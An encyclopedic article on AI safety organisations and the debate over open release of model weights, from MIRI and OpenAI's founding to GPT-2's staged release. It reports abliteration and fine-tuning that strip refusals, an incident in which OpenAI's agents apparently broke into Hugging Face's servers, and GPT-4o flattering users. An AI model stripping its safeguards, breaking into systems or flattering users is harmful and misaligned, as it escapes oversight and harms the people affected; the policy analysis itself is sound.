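# AI safety organisations and the debate over open release of AI models

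## What open release means and who works on harms from AI

Open release is the practice of publishing a finished AI model so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released large language models this way. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service, and OpenAI does both. AI safety organisations, whose main purpose is to reduce harm to society from AI, disagree about open release. They include charities, university centres, companies and government units, and the oldest date from about 2000. Some regard open release as a danger that grows as models improve, while others depend on it for their research.

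### Weights, services and downloads

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them little by little, using an enormous quantity of text, until the output becomes useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The weights are stored as files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has a copy has the model.

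Most people use AI without handling such a file. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to a data centre, where a filter may check it before the model processes it. Another filter may check the model's reply, and the service can keep a record of the exchange under the user's account. Businesses usually send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), but the requests take much the same route. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only in this way, while the developer keeps the weights.

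A user of an open-weight model downloads its files, often from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, and runs the model on a computer at home, in an office or in rented data-centre space. What the user types need not go to the developer. The user can also train the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. This costs a small fraction of the original training and can change the model's behaviour considerably.

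Size limits this freedom somewhat. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. But once one competent team modifies a model and posts its version online, other people need only download it.

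AI models can be fully closed, fully open, or somewhere in between. Bengio and colleagues give a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models that people can reach only through an app (Midjourney v7) or an API (Claude 4), and then services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights (GPT-5). Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 have downloadable weights, and a few projects also publish their training data and code. Making the weights downloadable is the step that matters most for misuse, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also places its critical boundary there.

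### What a developer gives up and what it keeps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: wider access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. The paper traces both the benefits and the risks to these properties, which is one reason the debate has been hard to settle.

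Developers who release a model openly cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Banned users may return under another name, but the developer of a downloaded model would not have seen the requests or had any accounts to ban.

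Developers also cannot enforce filters on an openly released model. They can publish a filter alongside the weights, and an honest business may welcome it, but anyone running the model can leave it off. The same is true of hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made, when the service adds them to the output.

Open release also makes it harder to repair a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had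 turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

Some safeguards come with the downloaded file, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo this training, sometimes by accident, because even harmless training examples can weaken refusals. Hobbyists also practise "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing anything. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

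Most of the remaining controls apply before release. A developer can keep hazardous material out of the training data, on the reasoning that nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired. It can fine-tune its own model for harm, as a hostile user would, and measure the result. It can also release the model in stages and write documentation that helps outsiders find faults.

It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this is a weak control. Tse and colleagues note that such restrictions do not reliably carry over when other people modify a model and upload it again.

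After release, control passes to other companies. Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse but not to a determined person, who can find a copy elsewhere. A business that offers an open-weight model to its customers can filter and monitor them much as OpenAI or Anthropic would. Many people use open-weight models through such services, so it is a little too simple to call the models unsupervised, but the people who most need monitoring can avoid it.

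Release is therefore irreversible, because a developer that discovers a problem afterwards cannot recall the copies already in circulation. This gives waiting a value that it lacks in most product decisions, since a company that holds its weights back for three months of testing can still publish them afterwards. But researchers and small firms go without the model in the meantime, and the fact that release is irreversible does not settle how long a developer should wait. A closed model may also not stay closed, because thieves could take the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

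Supporters of open release point out that it lets people study a model directly, adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that it spreads power over the technology beyond a few firms. An incident in 2026 strengthens their case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Supporters of restriction answer that open release also helps people who want to write malware or make a pathogen, and that no one can undo a release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed. Others take a middle position and think the answer depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. In 2024, Kapoor and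 Bommasani considered the existing research insufficient to measure it.

### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term much more strictly. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, rests on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To grant them, a developer must release, on open terms, the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

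Few well-known models meet the definition. Volunteers who tested it found that Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had legal terms that were too restrictive, or both. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says these results are not certifications.

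Some critics think the definition is too lenient because it allows developers to describe data they cannot legally share instead of releasing it. The Initiative replies that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing patient records.

A different approach comes from White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, a project with roots in the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They list 17 components of a model's development and sort releases into three classes:

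- Class III, "Open Model", needs the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including test results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, a full research paper and copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A release earns a class only if every required component carries a suitable open licence, with some leeway for the raw training data. White and colleagues wanted to make it harder to advertise a restricted model as open, a practice known as "openwashing". The two schemes can give different results for the same model. A model with permissively licensed weights and good documentation, but no training code, would reach Class III and still fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition.

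Governments have begun to adopt this vocabulary. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries agreed on four non-binding labels. "Weights Available AI" covers downloadable models whose licences restrict use, and "Open Weights AI" covers those under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and training data, with exceptions where sharing is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the text.

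In arguments about safety, people usually call a model open-weight whatever its licence permits. There is some reason for this, because a licence does little to stop someone who already has the file and intends to break the law. But an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose, so a developer who forbids harmful uses cannot call the model open source. White and colleagues therefore class BLOOM, a model by the research collaboration BigScience, as merely "source-available", even though its makers published far more than most companies do. The Open Source Initiative regards responsible use as a separate discussion, one for governments among others.

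### The organisations

Organisations that work on harms from AI differ in how closely they are involved in deciding whether to release a model. The table lists the main kinds, with two current examples of each.

| Kind | Legal form | Typical output | Examples | Usual contact with release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutes | University centre or nonprofit | Papers on risks, safeguards and release options | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley); Centre for the Governance of AI | Developers and officials read the papers when they write policy |
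| Independent evaluators | Nonprofit or company | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | METR; Gray Swan | Test models before or after release |
| Campaign and policy groups | Nonprofit or volunteer network | Open letters, protests, policy proposals | PauseAI; Future of Life Institute | Press lawmakers and companies from outside |
| Government institutes and offices | Unit of a ministry or public authority | Model tests, guidance, research grants | UK AI Security Institute; EU AI Office | Test models with developers' cooperation, or receive their incident reports |
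| Industry bodies | Nonprofit with companies among its members | Shared guidance on managing risk | Frontier Model Forum; Partnership on AI | Members can apply the guidance to their own releases |
| Groups on present harms | Nonprofit or charitable foundation | Studies of discrimination, work and surveillance | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI Now Institute | Mostly indirect, through regulators and consultations |

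Open release matters particularly to evaluators, who need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model closely but only the files and enough computing power to examine an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Some of the organisations most worried about open weights therefore stand to benefit from them in their own work.

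Different kinds of organisation often work together. Casper's co-authors come from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute, several universities and Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models. The organisations also draw on each other's work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined other ways to get the benefits of openness. Three years later, Tse and colleagues cited it in a guide that recommended staged release and controlled access for vetted researchers. Z.AI, which co-wrote the guide, had already released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It is plausible that the 2023 study influenced Z.AI, but a citation cannot show that the company would have acted differently without it.

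Groups concerned with present harms often avoid the phrase "AI safety", which many people associate with future catastrophes. The division also appears in official work. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to emerging risks from the most capable systems. They kept labour markets but left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

The division between the two camps does not closely match the division over open release. Some of the clearest harm from open models is already happening. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But an organisation that investigates discrimination may need more openness than open weights provide, because the weights alone do not include information about what data went into a model and how the developer cleaned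 it.

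## 2000 to 2018: the first institutes and the first arguments about openness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the oldest of today's AI safety organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to hasten the arrival of advanced AI, but Yudkowsky began to worry that a machine far more intelligent than people could harm them. By 2005, when the institute started work in Silicon Valley, it had turned to managing that danger, which most scientists in the field ignored. Its researchers worked mainly on "friendly AI", designs for AI that would stay well disposed to people as it became more capable. From 2006 the institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It sold the conference and its name in December 2012, and renamed itself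 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and started as part of what is now the Oxford Martin School, which the technology writer James Martin endowed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide readership, including several future founders of OpenAI. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become independent.

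The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with seed money from Tallinn. The centre studies threats to human survival, including AI. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the Boston area, with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in January 2015, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

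None of the four was building a system that people might want to download. Openness was a minor topic among them until a group that intended to build one announced its founding.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were its co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever directed research. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Thiel, had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received much less. OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It also published an email in which Musk had proposed the billion-dollar figure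 to avoid "sounding hopeless".

The founders had some reservations about openness from the start. On 20 November 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The announcement also included a qualification about safety at first. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the text says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now reads "as possible".

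In public, Musk and Altman argued that many AIs were safer than one. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether an open OpenAI would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or bad people got control of it. Musk added that AI should be an extension of individual human will.

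### Alexander's objection

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted that interview at length and criticised its reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong danger. Asking who will use a superhuman AI assumes that somebody can control it, and Alexander considered controlling it the hard part.

He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between two developers. Dr. Good will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The best hope is that the ablest researchers all join Dr. Good and build up a lead, but publishing their work would erase it. If Dr. Good works out the principles, posts them online and then pauses to test, Dr. Amoral or anyone else as careless can download them and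 start the AI without testing it.

The argument against openness also relies heavily on two other premises. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to overwhelming intelligence within weeks or months. Alexander pointed out that evolution took millions of years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons, and inferred that the last stretch might be short for machines too. The second premise is that AI is difficult to control. Google can patch Google Maps when it sometimes tells people to drive off cliffs, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Alexander acknowledged that the case for openness improves if either premise fails, and that where progress is slow and control is easy, open release does prevent one owner of the only AI from gathering too much power.

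He did not think that benefit was worth the risk. He argued that software monopolies had proved fragile, that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that an AI able to overpower a government before officials could react would already be a case of hard takeoff. This half of the essay is weaker because it relies on governments being able and willing to restrain whoever holds the technology, which supporters of open release doubt.

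The essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, emailed it to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI could be "very dangerous". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Sutskever summarised Alexander's reasoning accurately and did not dispute it. He told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the result. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

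Less than a month after OpenAI launched, its research director and one of its co-chairs privately regarded openness as temporary. Musk later sued Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity". The court dismissed the claims in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The court therefore did not decide what the founders owed the public.

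Some people concerned about advanced AI supported OpenAI's original position on openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would need, which Alexander had treated as a detail. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the safety community and thought many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power.

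### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom took up the question at greater length in a technical report in 2016, then in a journal article the next year. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed it directly. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. He treated it as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and noted that even the most open laboratory could go further, for example by installing microphones so that outsiders could hear its meetings. His list of things a developer might share does not include trained weights, which later became the main subject of the dispute.

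Bostrom found a fairly simple case for openness in the short term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them lets more people use what already exists. The long-term effect on progress is less certain. A law or custom that forces everyone to share could reduce the profits that pay for research, but would also spare researchers duplicated work and patent disputes. A single laboratory that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near term, and gave the example of automated vehicles, which might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year.

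The long-term analysis covers the control problem, which is how to build advanced AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to make sure that whoever commands it uses it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, making the race between developers closer, and involving more outsiders.

Bostrom gave the speed of AI progress the least weight. He expected a little more openness to change it only modestly. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and safety researchers gain less than others from extra openness because they already publish most of their work. But people alive today would benefit sooner, and advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes.

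He was much more worried about the race between developers. Developers differ in their ideas, data and computing power, and openness removes the first difference, so more of them arrive near the frontier together. If the leader has a working system but needs six more months to install and test its controls, it can take that time when it is two years ahead. When rivals are only a few weeks behind, it may lose its position to a team that skips the work, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will. The same applies to safety measures that slow a system down. If a safe AI runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

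A close race also has political effects. It makes a small group less likely to capture all the benefits, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. It also makes the world less likely to end up with a single authority able to solve global problems. Bostrom thought the lack of such an authority might be catastrophic if a future weapon were cheap to use and very expensive to defend against.

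Whether openness favours the already powerful depends, in Bostrom's analysis, on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, governments and rich companies have the advantage once everyone shares the same algorithms, but if ideas are scarce, openness helps small teams. He illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate *r* per year, and an AI needs *k* such ideas. A lone researcher working for *y* years succeeds with probability (1 − e^(−ry))^k, and a team of *n* with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k. At a rate of 0.01 over ten years, a team of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one missing idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. In a closed world each group must find all five for itself, so large groups dominate. If four are public, a lone researcher has only one left to find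 and so has a chance.

Bostrom also responded to the claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. He argued that they would not necessarily act in the interests of humans, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness might also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories that build on the same published code can copy the same flaw.

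Openness has one important advantage for control in his account, which is that outsiders can help. Developers find it easier to deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, since the second gets tested all the time. Outside experts can correct that bias, and they may care more about safety because they have less to gain from a product. His verdict therefore varies with what a developer shares:

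| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code, algorithms, scientific findings | Beneficial now, but risky close to the arrival of advanced AI because it tightens the race |
| Data | Similar to code, with privacy as an added concern; many datasets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, provided it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
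| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between competitors |

One compromise is to start open and close later, as Sutskever had proposed to Musk. Bostrom saw the appeal, since ideas published many years early would have spread anyway. But he argued that a developer that can close whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything, so the policy gives up one of the main reasons for openness. He added in a note that it may be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse.

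### What later events bore out

Alexander, Bostrom and OpenAI all wrote before anyone knew how much computing power the leading systems would need. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers, though useful, mattered less. By June 2017 his view had changed. He reported that researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of processors, and that the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI says it realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

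This undercut the picture of Dr. Amoral downloading the plans and flipping the switch. Alexander conceded the point in August 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he now calls himself neutral on open weights. He wrote that he and other early critics had not known about computing, training or scaling, and had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it become a leading laboratory. People who download an open-weight model today can use it but, in his words, "not improve upon it".

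That goes slightly too far, because fine-tuning can improve a model at particular tasks, but few people who download a model could train its successor. Neither early critic mentioned that the cost of computing protects against somebody who has only the recipe but does little to prevent misuse of a finished model whose weights are public.

Bostrom's analysis has held up better, partly because he did not reach a firm conclusion. He said that if all developers had the same algorithms, computing power would set them apart, and governments and wealthy companies would gain influence. His fear of a close race also seems justified. In 2026, Alexander estimated that the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed one, and said the gap had been about that size for several years. The leading developer in Bostrom's hypothetical example needed six months for its safety work. But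 open publication is not the only reason the race is close, since staff also move between companies and take ideas with them.

OpenAI may have intensified the race by existing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early critique, argued that a credible rival made DeepMind more dangerous, and that sharing results would create further rivals who might care less about safety. The question of a hard takeoff is still unresolved. AI did not go from the level of a cow to superintelligence in a month, but that does not rule out very fast progress from much more capable systems. Nor has anyone shown that Altman was right to expect that many AIs, controlled by many people, would restrain a dangerous one.

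### Restricted publication in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) argued for restriction on different grounds. Its 26 authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and other organisations. They considered what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and propaganda aimed at individuals. None of this requires a hard takeoff or a machine that escapes control, so a reader who found Alexander's scenario far-fetched could still accept the argument.

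Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that open publication had served AI research well, and they did not ask researchers to abandon it. They proposed that researchers look into several alternatives for work of special concern:

- Researchers could assess the risks before publishing and decide how much detail to release.
- A developer could let people use a system remotely under set conditions and never share the code. It could then limit the speed of use and forbid harmful purposes.
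- Trusted organisations could share some results only with one another.

The report also recommended learning from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Closed models today work roughly as the report proposed, with remote use under conditions, but the report deserves little credit for that because companies were already selling image recognition and similar services this way.

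MIRI went further, announcing in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because insights into how to make AI safe might also help others make it more powerful. Bostrom had thought openness about safety techniques was good as long as it did not reveal too much else, but MIRI had evidently come to doubt that it could meet that condition.

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, a distinction similar to Bostrom's. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

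OpenAI had signalled this earlier, on an undated web page from when Musk was still a sponsor. It wrote that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. By the time of the Charter, however, its leaders had also concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars, and investors in such a company have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Sutskever's email of January 2016 is decent evidence that the safety reasoning came first, but it does not show how much each motive counted once both were reasons to publish less. Critics raised that question in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2.

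## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2, publication norms and open replications

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages that continued a user's text by predicting one word after another. About half of its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but some samples described fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company would release a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the training data, the training code or the full model's weights. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk.

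The decision put into practice what OpenAI's Charter had announced ten months earlier. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use, worked on the decision. OpenAI called it an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

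### Nine months of staged release

At first OpenAI committed only to discussing the decision again after six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing increasingly large versions and studying how people used each one before releasing the next. The sizes below are in parameters, also called weights.

| Stage (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
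| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Better detector, updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how four partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 during the staged release, before the public had access to them. Cornell University measured whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the output. Under the standard agreement, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted papers for a safety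 review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

That arrangement let OpenAI decide who examined its model and what they published. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

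The Cornell researchers had a person pick the best samples of fake news. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. A second study used stories that no one had selected. Readers gave stories from the three versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from the smallest version to the largest. Many who noticed errors in a story explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

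Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each resulting model produced propaganda consistent with its source. GPT-2's output was also hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The gap matters because platforms handle so much human writing. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of it would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

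OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but most understood little about the technology, and nobody seemed to be writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring is therefore fair evidence only about amateurs.

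On 5 November OpenAI released the full model. Its reasons included that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan to give the field a complete test case to learn from.

The full model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI itself had released in August, but 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. The small gain over the previous stage is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A developer that compares each release only with the one before could reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps, although in this case the total increase was also small.

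### The critics and the students

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Critics also objected that nobody could reproduce the results while the data, code and weights were secret. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, which called for full release, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common belief that access to AI is always good.

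OpenAI's defence was that it wanted to set a precedent. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long argued about when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. This defence works even if GPT-2 was harmless, but setting a precedent with a harmless model can also teach people to ignore the next warning. Some press coverage made that more likely. On the day of the final release, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) used the phrase "too dangerous to release", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

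Clark has since returned to the decision in an essay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his point that someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had never withheld, in 90 minutes for about $20.

Training the full version in 2019 was harder, but students managed it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, built a replica and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He acknowledged in *Addendum* that his copy was much worse than the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2* while OpenAI was still withholding its version. They wanted to let others build on the model and to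 show that a malicious group could have done the same.

For a while, other groups followed OpenAI in withholding models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model they had designed to write fake news so they could study it. Hugging Face also kept some models private. But withholding models only worked if every capable group agreed to it, and the team at Brown did not.

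### When publication helps attackers

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute took their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term for a security practice that the 2018 report on malicious use had recommended as a model. Gokaslan replied that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosure, whereas OpenAI had waited several. Grover's developers argued that defenders need to study an attack and that attackers could build their own model anyway.

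Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds. They argued that publication helps attackers most when attackers can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Released code mainly helps people with modest skills, and released weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

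Software flaws do well on this test because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge, by contrast, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

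Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that much AI misuse, like a flaw in a physical lock, is hard to fix with an update, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detection software might catch some fakes, but only if someone monitors private calls and accepts false alarms. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector, which is a reason not to release the detector publicly.

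Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, so a finding that publication helps attackers would not by itself justify secrecy.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most disputable step was to reject researchers' common excuse that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. They told researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a field that can agree on a rule, since everyone could otherwise use the same excuse, but, as OpenAI discovered, it is less useful to a single developer who already knows that others will publish.

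### Norms for researchers

The Partnership on AI, an industry body, tried to create such a rule. It held a discussion with OpenAI about publication in March 2019, began a project that June, and published its advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The Partnership found wide disagreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

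The paper's six recommendations are mild:

- Individual researchers should report what is new in their work, why they did it, what might follow from it and how much computing power they used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal habit.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project, and praise staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review, and set up a separate review for risky papers.

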